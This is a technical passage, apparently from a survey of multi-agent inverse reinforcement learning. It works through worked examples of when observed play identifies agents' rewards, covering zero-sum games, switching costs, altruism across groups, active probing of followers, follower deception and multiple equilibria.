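Suppose player 1's payoff in a one-shot game is f(a) + g(b), where a is player 1's action and b is player 2's. Since g(b) doesn't depend on a, it cancels when player 1 compares actions, which leaves f(a) − f(a') = τ_1 log[μ(a)/μ(a')]. Player 1's behaviour therefore gives no information about g. But if the game is zero-sum, player 2 receives −f(a) − g(b), and player 2's behaviour gives g(b) − g(b') = −τ_2 log[ν(b)/ν(b')]. The two players' strategies together determine the whole payoff table up to one additive constant.

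The assumed link between the players' rewards identifies g, which separability alone does not do. An observer who gets this link wrong will also get the sign of g wrong. For example, the advertising firms' behaviour is consistent with their being exact opponents (b = 1) or having identical interests (b = −1).

Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that in a zero-sum Markov game with separable rewards, the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant. They argue that, in each state, the equations for player 1's part of the reward have a coefficient matrix of rank |A| − 1, where |A| is the number of player 1's actions, and so determine that part up to a constant. But the other side of those equations contains differences between value functions, and the observer doesn't know these differences. The argument is complete only if γ = 0, and even then the constant can differ from state to state.

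A separable zero-sum reward has m + n − 1 free parameters in each state, and the two players' behaviour gives m + n − 2 equations. For γ > 0, this leaves one parameter per state undetermined, the same ambiguity as for a single agent in one environment.

The corridor shows how much it can matter. Suppose both robots go half the time in both states, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. Zero rewards explain this behaviour. So does the following zero-sum game, in which each robot that goes adds 1.8 to robot 1's reward and subtracts 1.8 from robot 2's:

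| Robot 1's reward | Both wait | One robot goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | −0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Jammed corridor | −3.1 | −1.3 | 0.5 |

Robot 1 now values a clear corridor 4 more than a jammed one, and robot 2 has the opposite preference. In the clear corridor, going earns robot 1 an extra 1.8 immediately, but half the time it causes a jam that reduces robot 1's future return by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The gain equals the expected loss, so robot 1 is indifferent and goes half the time. In a jam, going also earns 1.8 but gives up a 50% chance of clearing the corridor, which is the same expected loss. For robot 2, the gains and losses are swapped, so it is also indifferent. If we widened the corridor so that it never jammed, robot 1 would go 86% of the time and robot 2 only 14%. With zero rewards, both would still go half the time.

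Separability is also a very strong assumption about the game. In a one-shot game, it means that the difference in player 1's reward between any two actions is the same whatever player 2 does, so neither player has a reason to respond to the other. The stag hunt, matching pennies and the entry game all violate the assumption, because the best action in each depends on what the other player does. In a Markov game with separable rewards, the players can still interact through the transition law, as the robots do when they cause a jam. The assumption is most believable when the players affect each other only by changing the state.

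### Payoffs with a known structure

Sometimes an observer needs only one part of the reward, or already knows another part from a different source. *Identifying Dynamic Games with Switching Costs* (Sanches, Silva Junior and Srisuma, 2015) shows how to recover the cost of changing from one action to another, such as the cost of entering a market, without knowing the discount factor or the profits firms make once they are in.

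Their method makes three assumptions about what depends on what:

- Last year's actions don't affect this year's profit, apart from the switching cost.
- A firm's switching cost doesn't depend on what its rivals do this year.
- Given this year's actions and market conditions, last year's actions don't help to predict next year's conditions.

In the two-firm entry game, these assumptions mean that both this year's profit and everything that follows depend only on who is in the market this year. So the observer can combine them into two unknown numbers. Let λ_out be the total advantage of being in the market rather than out if the rival is out this year, before any entry cost, and let λ_in be the same advantage if the rival is in. At τ = 1, if the rival is in with probability q, the firm's log-odds of being in are

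(1 − q)λ_out + qλ_in − c,

where c is the entry cost for a firm that was out last year and zero for a firm that was in.

A firm that was in last year has log-odds of 2.48 when q = 0.316 and 0.96 when q = 0.724. Solving the two equations with unrounded values gives λ_out = 3.65 and λ_in = −0.06. These imply that, without an entry cost, a firm that was out would have log-odds of 1.42 when its rival was also out and 0.23 when its rival was in. The observed values are 0.42 and −0.77. Both are lower by 1, which is the entry cost. Either comparison is enough to calculate the entry cost, so the second is a check on the assumptions.

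The observer did not need to know how the 3.65 divides between this year's monopoly profit (2) and the discounted benefit of starting next year as an incumbent (1.65), because a different split would give the same entry cost.

With a single firm, the entry cost is the difference in log-odds between a firm that was in last year and one that was out. Here that calculation would give 2.06 if the rival was out last year and 1.74 if it was in, roughly twice the true cost. These values are too high because a firm that was in last year also faces a rival that is less likely to be in this year, and the difference in log-odds includes this advantage.

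Sanches and colleagues give the general condition for this to work, which is that no choice of the λ values can reproduce the effect of the switching costs on the log-odds. The condition fails when there is both an entry cost and a scrap value.

 

Suppose we raise the entry cost, the scrap value, λ_out and λ_in by the same amount. A firm that was out then pays more to enter, a firm that was in gives up more scrap value by staying, and the higher λ values cancel both changes. We can therefore recover only the entry cost minus the scrap value from behaviour.

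When firms have more actions, the observer has to fix more of the switching costs in advance. For two firms with three actions each, comparing one action with the reference action gives 9 equations, one for each pair of actions the firms could have taken last year. Three of these equations are needed to determine the λ values, so the observer can recover at most 6 switching costs. If the rivals' behaviour varies enough, the observer can recover the remaining costs by assuming that switching back to the reference action costs nothing.

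Economists can sometimes estimate the profits separately, for example from prices and quantities sold. Adding the switching costs then gives the firm's whole reward, still without needing γ. Sanches and colleagues also identify γ if a certain matrix is invertible. But each row of the matrix is the difference between two probability distributions over next year's state, so it sums to zero and the matrix can't be invertible. Their argument still works if the matrix's rank is one below full and the firm's expected reward, including its entropy bonus, is not the same in every state.

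An observer can test the third assumption directly by checking whether last year's actions improve predictions of next year's conditions. The first assumption is harder to test. If firms earn an extra 0.5 a year from loyal customers once they have been in the market for a year, the method will estimate an entry cost of 1.5 instead of 1. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but they imply different outcomes if the government were to pay half of the entry cost.

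## Observing agents with different partners

Exclusion restrictions work because a variable that doesn't affect an agent's reward changes how the other agents play. Replacing the other agents has the same effect and doesn't require such a variable. If we pair an agent with a new partner, the agent's reward function stays the same, but the partner's policy changes the weights used to average that reward over the partner's actions, and the probabilities of the states that follow each of the agent's actions.

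### What a second partner adds

In the stag hunt, let x be how much more stag is worth to a hunter than hare when the other hunts stag, and y the same difference when the other hunts hare. The true values are 3 and −1, which the observer doesn't know. With a partner who hunts stag with probability q, the hunter's log-odds of stag at τ = 1 are qx + (1 − q)y. Suppose the observer watches the hunter with one partner who hunts stag 94% of the time and another who does so half the time. The hunter hunts stag 94% and 73% of the time respectively, which gives

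0.94x + 0.06y = 2.76

0.50x + 0.50y = 1.00

and the solution is x = 3 and y = −1. The observer needed to know nothing about what the partners want, and the partners need not be in equilibrium. One of them could be a machine that tosses a coin. But the hunter must know how often each partner hunts stag and play a soft best response to it. A hunter who is still getting used to a new partner doesn't satisfy the second equation.

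As with excluded variables, small differences between partners magnify errors. An error of 0.05 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate of x − y by about 0.11 in this example, but would change it by about 0.8 if the second partner always hunted stag.

In a one-shot game where the others have m joint actions, the observer needs to see the agent play against m linearly independent mixtures of those actions. The observer can then work out how the agent's reward differs between any two of its own actions, for each joint action of the others. As with the advertising firms, the observer still can't tell how much the agent likes what the others do.

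In a Markov game, an error d in the reward can go unnoticed only if its average against each partner k has the form γE[Φ_k(s')|s,a_i] − Φ_k(s). Φ_k can differ between partners because the agent's value function does. Equivalently, against each partner, the discounted total of d from any starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does. Potential shaping always meets this condition, as do rewards for the others' actions if the agent can't influence the state.

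In the shared corridor, each partner policy gives two equations for a robot's eight rewards. Three policies give six equations, which are independent if the partners' rates of going differ suitably in both states. This leaves two numbers undetermined, the values of a shaping potential in the two states. The ambiguity no longer includes the zero-average terms that made the observer's predictions fail when a partner changed.

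### Agents who care about each other

Villin and Dimitrakakis use changes of partner to separate what an agent wants for itself from what it wants for others. In a group of n agents, agent i's reward is

R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ r_k(s,a_k),

where the sum runs over the other members. Here r_i is agent i's intrinsic reward and λ_i is its altruism level, which is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for a hostile one. The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, that an agent has the same altruism level in every group, and, for the theorems, that everyone has the same known temperature.

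A new partner helps more here than it does with general rewards. Since r_i doesn't depend on the partner's action, changing the partner changes the transitions a selfish agent faces but not its averaged reward. This is equivalent to moving the agent to a new environment, the setting where Cao and colleagues could identify a single agent's reward up to a constant.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, and suppose that a selfish robot goes on 80% of its visits to the clear corridor and half of its visits to a jam, while its partner goes half the time in both. One reward that fits this behavior makes the two states equally valuable to the robot. Another makes the clear corridor worth 4 less than a jam, so the robot goes partly because going may cause a jam. Now suppose the robot has a new partner, who goes on only 10% of visits to the clear corridor but still half of visits to a jam. Under the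 first reward, the robot still goes on 80% of its visits to the clear corridor. Under the second, it goes on 56%, because going now rarely causes a jam.

Observing a single group identifies selfish agents' intrinsic rewards only up to averaged shaping. Villin and Dimitrakakis claim the same for any known altruism levels (Proposition 1), but their proof fails for altruistic agents. If we add an averaged shaping term to the partner's intrinsic reward, the change averages to a function of the state alone, whatever agent i does in that state. The proof cancels this with a change in agent i's value function, but the two generally don't cancel, because the effect of the change in the value function depends on agent i's action. An altruistic agent that can influence the next state would therefore change its behavior. Altruistic agents' rewards are normally just as ambiguous as selfish agents', with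 one free function of the state for each agent, but the ambiguity takes a different form.

Corollary 1 adds a second group. For each action a of agent i, let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities that the first group's other members induce, and T'_a the matrix for the second group. Stack the blocks

[ I − γT_a , I − γT'_a ]

for all actions. If the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, a selfish agent's intrinsic reward is identified up to a constant. The argument is short. Any remaining error in the reward must be explained by a change in the value function in each group, and the rank condition allows only constant changes. In the corridor, the condition holds whenever the two partners go at different rates in at least one of the states.

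Under Corollary 1, an altruistic agent's intrinsic reward is identified only up to a state-dependent shift, because changes in the other members' rewards could cancel the shift. By Corollary 2, these shifts also reduce to constants if every agent appears in two groups and the rank condition holds for each pair of groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis write that one extra agent and, in the best case, three groups are enough.

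Observing agents with different partners doesn't always identify their intrinsic rewards. Suppose four fully cooperative agents play in three groups of three: agents 1, 2 and 3, then 1, 2 and 4, then 1, 3 and 4. Each agent's reward is the sum of its group's intrinsic rewards. Adding any function h of the state to the intrinsic rewards of agents 2, 3 and 4, and subtracting 2h from agent 1's, leaves every group's sum unchanged, so no agent's behaviour changes, however different the transitions are. Observing agents 2, 3 and 4 together would normally reveal h, because their sum changes by 3h.

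Theorem 1 goes further, stating that the same rank condition is necessary and sufficient for behaviour to determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to constants. The idea is that changes in other rewards would have to offset a change in λ_i, and these offsets would differ between groups. But in a game with only one state, the required rank is 1 and the condition always holds, even though altruism has no effect on anyone's behaviour. The theorem also needs the condition that an agent can steer towards states in which its partners do better or worse.

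Assumptions remove other ambiguities. Assuming a common temperature sets the scale of everyone's rewards and also affects the estimated altruism levels. In a group of two, an observer who wrongly assumes that agent i and its partner k have equal temperatures will estimate agent i's altruism as λ_i τ_k/τ_i. If agent i is twice as noisy as its partner, it will appear half as altruistic as it is.

The own-action assumption rules out intrinsic rewards that depend on what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that it isn't restrictive, because any interaction can be made part of the state. For instance, the state could record the last joint action, with the reward for it paid one step later. This lets the model describe any joint-action reward, but identification is lost, because potential shaping in the original game becomes a reward for the enlarged state that can't be detected with any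 partner. The rank condition therefore fails in the enlarged game whenever the original game has more than one state.

### Estimating altruism from several groups

The rank condition is hard to check with finite data, so Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate rewards and altruism levels with two Bayesian methods, which combine the observations with a prior over rewards. Both average over a range of temperatures instead of assuming that the temperature is known.

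The direct method proposes intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, then calculates the QRE they imply for each group and the likelihood of the observed actions under that QRE. This is slow because it requires solving a game for every proposal. The policy-based method first samples policies that are plausible given each group's actions. It then weights each candidate reward in proportion to its prior probability times exp(−cΔ), where Δ measures how far the sampled policies are from equilibrium under that reward and c sets how strictly to penalize the distance.

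Villin and Dimitrakakis try two versions of Δ. The improvement gap is the most that any agent could gain, entropy bonus included, by switching policy while the others kept theirs. The stability gap is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states, between any agent's policy and its soft best response. It takes less computation because it requires only the Q-values of the current policies. They say the policy-based method needs no assumption about rationality. But both gaps are zero exactly at a QRE, so the method still favours rewards under which play is close to a QRE.

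The main test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents could form four groups of three, and every method received 200 trajectories in total, each 1,000 steps long. The agents' altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. In the table, random guessing would give an altruism error of 1, and the errors in the intrinsic rewards are multiples of the best method's error. MAMQL and MAAIRL are earlier methods that learn from a single group.

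| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, stability gap | 4 | 0.024 | 1 |
| Policy-based, stability gap | 1 | 0.352 | 7.3 |
| Policy-based, improvement gap | 4 | 0.392 | 5.2 |
| Policy-based, improvement gap | 1 | 1.431 | 15.4 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 23.5 |
| MAAIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 23.9 |

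Spreading the same amount of data over four groups reduced the altruism error of the best method by a factor of almost 15. The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four, even though one group can't identify the rewards. The missing information probably came from its prior. The methods used the fact that intrinsic rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian prior favoured some values in that range. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made this prior nearly uniform, the estimates of the intrinsic rewards became no better than guesses, even for the policy-based method. Weak priors also make the sampling harder, so we can't tell from this how much the data alone would have determined.

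In a second set of games, with four players and a pool of six agents, the direct method became less accurate with more data, perhaps because larger datasets made the equilibria harder to fit. Observing five groups gave much better estimates than observing one. Since the total amount of data was fixed, adding more groups left fewer observations of each.

The other experiment used a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, one to cook it and one to do both, and all were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After learning from 1,000 trajectories, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner. It maximized the replaced chef's estimated intrinsic reward plus a chosen multiple of the remaining chef's. They then compared how well the remaining chef did with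 how well it would have done if the partner had known the true rewards:

| Source of the partner's policy | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed policy | – | – | 0.548 |

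With rewards learned from three pairs, a partner set to be more altruistic helped the chef more, although no chef in the data had been altruistic. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the partner's altruism level did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was acting on wrong estimates of what the chef wanted. The simulated chefs satisfied the model's assumptions, including intrinsic rewards that depend only on their own actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people who violate them.

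### Choosing the partner's policy

An observer who can take part in the game doesn't have to wait for informative partners. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi let the leader try one policy after another and watch how the follower responds to each. They measure a learned reward by how much the leader would lose by acting on it instead of the true reward, because the leader wants to know the follower's reward only to choose a good policy. The reward is strategically identifiable if that loss can be made as small as we like, even if many different rewards would serve equally well.

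Passive observation can fail even this weaker test, because of the pairs of indistinguishable followers described earlier. Lemma 2 uses such a pair to show that no method that relies only on responses to one fixed policy can guarantee a loss below a certain constant with probability above one half, however many responses are observed. At an inverse temperature of 1, with leader rewards between 0 and 1, that constant is about 0.08. The two followers are chosen to suit the fixed policy, so the lemma describes the worst case.

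If the leader in the earlier example experimented by switching to always playing a_1, a hundred responses would be enough to tell the two followers apart about 99 times out of 100.

How fast can a leader learn if it chooses every policy well? Bergerault and colleagues describe the follower's reward by d unknown weights on known features, and let R_max be the largest reward the leader can get. They prove that for d ≥ 32 and K ≥ 4d rounds, some game makes every method lose at least

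(R_max/44)·√(d/K)

on average. In the game they construct, the leader has d actions. One of them makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, and the rest make no difference. The leader must find the useful one, but any probability it gives to one action has to come from the others. To halve the guaranteed loss, it needs four times as many rounds.

Their algorithm approaches this rate by choosing policies for what they will reveal. The amount a policy μ reveals about the weights is its Fisher information,

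I_μ = η² Cov[ψ_μ(b)],

where η is the follower's inverse temperature and ψ_μ(b) contains the features of the follower's action b, averaged over the leader's actions. The covariance is over the follower's responses. If every response has the same average features, the covariance is zero and the policy teaches the leader nothing. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Play a warm-up schedule of policies, calculated in advance to cover every direction in which the weights can affect behaviour.
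2. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood from all responses so far.
3. Add up the information collected so far in a matrix G, and choose the policy that maximizes the trace of G⁻¹I_μ. This favours policies that are informative about the weights the leader knows least about.
4. Observe the follower's response, and return to step 2.

After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, the leader's loss is at most of order R_max·d/√K with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the weights. This bound shrinks with K at the best possible rate, but its dependence on d is worse than the lower bound's by a factor of √d, which is 10 for a follower with 100 weights. The paper also states an average bound of order √(d/K), which would close the gap, but its high-probability bound implies only d/√K.

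The guarantee requires a long warm-up of order ηS·e^(2ηS)·|B|·d² rounds, where S bounds the length of the weight vector and |B| is the number of follower actions. The exponential appears because a follower with strong preferences and little noise hardly ever takes its worse actions. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) had already used Fisher information to choose a leader's actions, but they proved only that the estimates converge eventually, with no bound for a given number of rounds.

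Bergerault and colleagues tested their algorithm on an existing simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. Rangers choose one of 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher then chooses one of 23 places to hunt. The poacher's reward depends on the share of a place that the patrol covers, the value of the animals there and the product of the two. The true weights on these features are 0, 1 and −2/3, so patrols deter the poacher most where the animals are most valuable.

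The rangers observed up to 1,600 poacher actions, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The active algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including random patrols and methods that learned from responses to a patrol policy that was already optimal. Its advantage over the best of these methods was small for the objective the rangers had during learning, but clearer when they were given new objectives, such as protecting particular parts of the park, and had to plan new patrols from the reward they had learned. Observing poachers under a patrol policy that is optimal for one objective shows how they respond to that policy, but planning for other objectives requires more information.

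These runs used either no warm-up or one of 50 rounds, and the choice made little difference. For this park, the formula gives roughly 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the good results, and it looks very cautious.

A small artificial game shows when actively choosing the leader's policies matters most. Only the leader's first action affects the follower's reward, and it earns the leader about 0.88 on average. The leader's other actions all earn a safe 0.75. A leader who hasn't yet learned the follower's reward might expect only 0.5 from the first action, and if it sticks to the safe actions, it learns nothing more about that reward. The active algorithm learned the reward quickly, while leaders who picked policies at random did worse as the number of uninformative actions grew.

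All of this concerns a one-shot game played repeatedly. In a Markov game, the leader would also have to steer play towards informative states, a problem Bergerault and colleagues leave open. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) formulates a version of this problem in which a learner infers an expert's reward while playing a Markov game with that expert.

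### When the agent knows that it is being probed

A poacher who realizes that the rangers are studying him has a reason to mislead them. The active algorithm assumes that he responds to each patrol as if it were the last. If he cares about future patrols, he may give up some ivory now so that the rangers later patrol the wrong places.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the follower could gain by deceiving the leader. We can describe its example as a negotiation in which the leader makes either a tough or a generous offer. She gets 1 if the follower accepts a tough offer and 0 otherwise. He gets 1 from accepting a generous offer, 0 from accepting a tough one, and 0.1 from refusing either. He knows how often she makes tough offers, but must respond before seeing which kind he has received. If he behaves honestly,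 she learns that she can be tough 90% of the time and he will still be just willing to accept, so she gets 0.9 on average. If he instead behaves as if refusing gave him 0.99, she concludes that she can be tough only 1% of the time. Her average payoff then falls to 0.01, and his rises from 0.1 to 0.99.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can always efficiently compute a near-optimal lie about his own. The leader could catch a follower whose responses didn't fit any payoffs, but no amount of probing can expose one who consistently responds as someone with different payoffs would. Their followers play exact best responses, but probing also can't expose a follower who consistently imitates someone else's soft best responses.

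Keeping the leader's payoffs secret only partly protects her from manipulation. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower who starts with no information about those payoffs can learn the best manipulation from a manageable number of the leader's reactions. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows the leader's rewards can steer her towards an outcome he prefers if she ignores his payoffs and only learns which of her own actions earn most.

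The most practical reply is to react slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an agent with discount factor γ and payoffs between 0 and 1. If the learner doesn't use a response until D rounds later, misleading it can gain the agent at most

ε = γ^D/(1 − γ),

so the agent will never give up more than ε in the current round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds reduces ε to about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, it takes a delay of more than 750 rounds, and for an agent that doesn't discount the future, no delay is long enough. Haghtalab and colleagues build learning algorithms that tolerate errors of size ε in the agent's responses. Bergerault and colleagues' estimates assume exact soft best responses, and it isn't known how well they would survive such errors.

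Another approach is to plan for deception. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) looks for the leader policy with the highest payoff when each type of follower imitates whichever type suits it best. The leader then tries to limit what the follower can gain by pretending, rather than to identify his true type. There is also some evidence that the worst cases are unusual. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that learning can't succeed in every game, but that in most games a leader who starts without information can learn effectively against a fully informed follower.

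## Estimating rewards when a game has several equilibria

The calculations so far assume that all the data from a group of agents come from one equilibrium. But two identical groups can settle on different equilibria of the same game, and an observer who combines their data may recover rewards that fit neither group.

Freihaut and Ramponi avoid this difficulty by saying that entropy regularization gives every Markov game a unique QRE. Their source is *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), but its theorem covers a much smaller class of games. *DIML* (2026), which infers the payoff rules that a group of learning agents share, credits Freihaut and Ramponi with uniqueness results.

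### Where a QRE is unique

The theorem applies to networks of agents in which each linked pair plays a one-shot game. Each agent uses the same action against all its neighbours, and some weighted sum of everyone's payoffs is always zero. If every agent has a positive temperature, the network has exactly one QRE.

The reason is easiest to see with two players. Let player 2 pay player 1 the amount M(a,b), and suppose that (μ,ν) and (μ',ν') are both QREs. In each of them, τ_1 log μ(a) equals player 1's expected payoff from a plus a constant. Subtract the second equation from the first, multiply by μ(a) − μ'(a) and sum over a. The constants cancel, which leaves

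τ_1 Σ [μ(a) − μ'(a)][log μ(a) − log μ'(a)] = Σ [μ(a) − μ'(a)] M(a,b) [ν(b) − ν'(b)].

The left-hand side is never negative and is zero only if μ = μ'. Player 2's equation has the same right-hand side with the opposite sign, because player 2's payoffs are −M. Adding the two equations gives two non-negative terms that sum to zero, so both are zero and the two QREs are the same.

Leonardos and colleagues also use this cancellation to show that a smooth form of Q-learning converges to the QRE from any starting point where every action has some probability. They then test what happens if some agents don't explore, using a chain of seven agents in which each is rewarded for matching the next agent's action and differing from the previous one's. With no exploration, the even-numbered agents ended up with different policies in each of 100 runs. When only the first three agents explored, the policies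 of agents 4 and 6 still varied from run to run. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same QRE.

The uniqueness proof extends to two-player zero-sum Markov games if each player's payoff includes its own entropy bonus minus the opponent's, as in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*. The state values are then the unique solution of a contraction equation, and given those values, each state is a one-shot zero-sum game. If each player receives only its own bonus, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's definition, the players' future values no longer add up to zero and the cancellation fails, so this proof doesn't establish uniqueness from opposed rewards alone.

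A high enough temperature guarantees a unique QRE in any game. Suppose a one-shot game has n agents, each agent's rewards span a range of at most R, and the change in a policy is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. If no other agent's policy changes by more than δ, the expected reward of each of an agent's actions changes by at most (n − 1)Rδ/2, and its soft best response changes by at most (n − 1)Rδ/(2τ). So if τ is above (n − 1)R/2, replacing every policy with a soft best response brings any two sets of policies closer together, and there can be only one QRE. In a Markov game, the required temperature also depends on γ.

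In the stag hunt, hunting stag is worth 3 more than hunting hare if the other hunter hunts stag and 1 less if the other hunts hare, so this bound is 1.5. The bound is conservative, since the game has one QRE at any common temperature above about 0.28 and three below that. The cancellation doesn't help here because both hunters gain from matching, which gives the right-hand sides of their equations the same sign.

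### One equilibrium at a time

At τ = 0.25, or an inverse temperature of 4, a QRE of the stag hunt solves log[p/(1 − p)] = 4(4p − 1). The first three rows of this table give its solutions, and the last row mixes data from the lowest and highest in equal parts:

| Source of the data | How often each hunter hunts stag | Stag's advantage inferred from log-odds | Stag's true expected advantage at that rate |
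|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest QRE | 2.8% | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Middle QRE | 13.3% | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Highest QRE | All but 6 hunts in a million | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Equal mix of lowest and highest | 51.4% | 0.01 | 1.06 |

The averaged-reward formula holds at all three QREs, as it did at τ = 0.2, so an observer with data from any one of them correctly infers stag's expected advantage at that equilibrium.

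In the last row, no hunter in either group is close to indifferent, but the observer pools the two groups' data and concludes that the hunters are. The observer has applied the log-odds formula to the average of the two groups' policies, and no hunter follows that average policy. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

Pooling is detectable because it makes the hunters' choices correlated. In a QRE the hunters randomize independently, so if each hunts stag 51% of the time, both should do so in about 26% of hunts. In the pooled data both do so in 50% of hunts, and the correlation between their choices is 0.95.

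Economists face this problem whenever they combine data from several markets. *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples* (2020) notes that applied researchers often assume the same choice probabilities in every market and year, which lets them estimate one set of parameters from datasets of 23 to 1,600 markets. The paper develops a test of this assumption and cites earlier tests for several equilibria across markets by de Paula and Tang (2012) for one-shot games and Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) for dynamic games.

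Agents' actions can be correlated even when all the data come from one equilibrium. Two hunters who both see the weather may hunt stag on the same days, and an observer without weather records would see the same correlation as if the hunters had switched between equilibria. *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (2020) designs tests for games in which a hidden, persistent factor of this kind links the players' information. The tests compare players' decisions across periods of the same game.

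If the observer can tell which group plays which equilibrium, having two is an advantage. Let x be stag's advantage when the other hunter hunts stag and y its advantage when the other hunts hare. The lowest and highest QREs then give

0.028x + 0.972y = −0.89

x = 3.00

and so y = −1. The two equilibria do the same work as two partners, without anyone having to change partners.

The second equation is hard to obtain in practice. In most samples of 10,000 hunts at the highest QRE, a hunter would never choose hare, and the observer could conclude only that x is at least about 2. Combined with the first equation, this bound shows that y is at most −0.97. The observer would know that the game is a stag hunt but not how much the hunters value coordinating on stag.

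### Predicting play after a change

Suppose the observer has recovered the stag hunt's payoffs exactly, and someone introduces a fee of 1 for hunting stag. At τ = 0.25 the new game has three QREs, in which each hunter hunts stag 0.03%, 50% or 99.97% of the time. The rewards don't determine which of these the hunters will play.

A natural rule is to assume that agents stay at the equilibrium closest to the one they were playing, as if the payoffs had changed gradually. Hunters would keep hunting whatever they had been hunting, hare or stag. But the equilibrium they were playing can disappear. If hunters at the lowest QRE receive a bonus of 0.07 for hunting stag, they will hunt it 5.6% of the time instead of 2.8%. With a bonus of 0.08, the two lower QREs disappear, and in the only one left both hunters almost always hunt stag. An error of 0.01 in a recovered payoff could therefore change the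 prediction from rarely hunting stag to almost always hunting it.

A temporary change can also have permanent effects. If the hunters' temperature rises from 0.25 to 0.3 and they adapt, they will move to the equilibrium where both hunt stag, because the lowest QRE disappears and no other remains. They will stay there when the temperature returns to 0.25. Their behaviour will then be the opposite of what it was under the same rewards and temperature, so an observer couldn't predict it from those alone without knowing the hunters' history.

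Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study this effect with agents that use smooth Q-learning. In their stag hunt, each hunter earns 3 if both hunt stag, while hunting hare earns 2 if the other hunts stag and 1.5 if the other hunts hare. Hare is the safer choice, so the effect is reversed. Hunters at temperature 0.2 can hunt stag 99% of the time. If their temperature rises above about 0.36 for long enough, they switch to hare, and after it falls back to 0.2 they hunt stag less than 0.1% of the time.

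In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulations of games like this one, where the agents' interests are aligned, both agents reached the safer equilibrium if even one of them explored enough. When two agents wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the result depended on when and how strongly each explored. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that a period of exploration can raise or lower agents' eventual payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. An observer who adopts a rule for selecting an equilibrium is therefore making an assumption about how the agents learn, and needs separate evidence for it.

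Agents may also take time to reach any equilibrium. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) says that firms are more likely to have mistaken beliefs about rivals in new markets and after regulatory changes, and cites studies of deregulated telecommunications and electricity markets. People often want predictions for such markets.

### Estimating from observed choice frequencies

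The estimators that economists use most often work in two steps and avoid solving for equilibria. The first step estimates each agent's choice probabilities and the transition law from the data. The second treats these estimates as the environment each agent faces and finds the payoffs that best explain the agent's choices. According to the survey, these methods are especially well suited to data from many independent markets. Pooling several equilibria is also a danger with such data.

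The asymptotic least squares estimators of Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler put many two-step methods in one form. Let p̂ be the list of estimated choice probabilities, and Ψ(p̂,θ) the soft best responses to p̂ when the payoff parameters are θ. The estimator chooses θ to minimize

[p̂ − Ψ(p̂,θ)]ᵀ W [p̂ − Ψ(p̂,θ)],

where W is a matrix of weights. At the true values, p = Ψ(p,θ) in every QRE, so the estimator works whichever equilibrium the agents play. The choice of W affects only the precision, and the best choice gives less weight to the noisier equations.

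In two-step methods, errors in p̂ carry over into the estimate of θ because the second step treats p̂ as correct. These errors can be large in small samples. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) proposed a nested pseudo-likelihood method that estimates θ from p̂, replaces p̂ with the soft best responses that this θ implies, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Each round uses the structure of the game to improve the choice probabilities, without solving for an equilibrium.

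The repetition can also make small errors larger. Suppose the observer of the stag hunt knows that stag's two advantages are in the ratio 3 to −1, but not their scale. Each hunter's log-odds are then k(4p − 1), where p is the other's rate of stag and k is unknown. The true k is 4. Let the hunters play the middle QRE, and let sampling error put the first hunter's rate one percentage point above the second's. A single k can't explain the gap, so the update passes it from each hunter to the other. Near this QRE, a small rise in one hunter's rate raises the other's best response by

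16 × 0.133 × 0.867 ≈ 1.84

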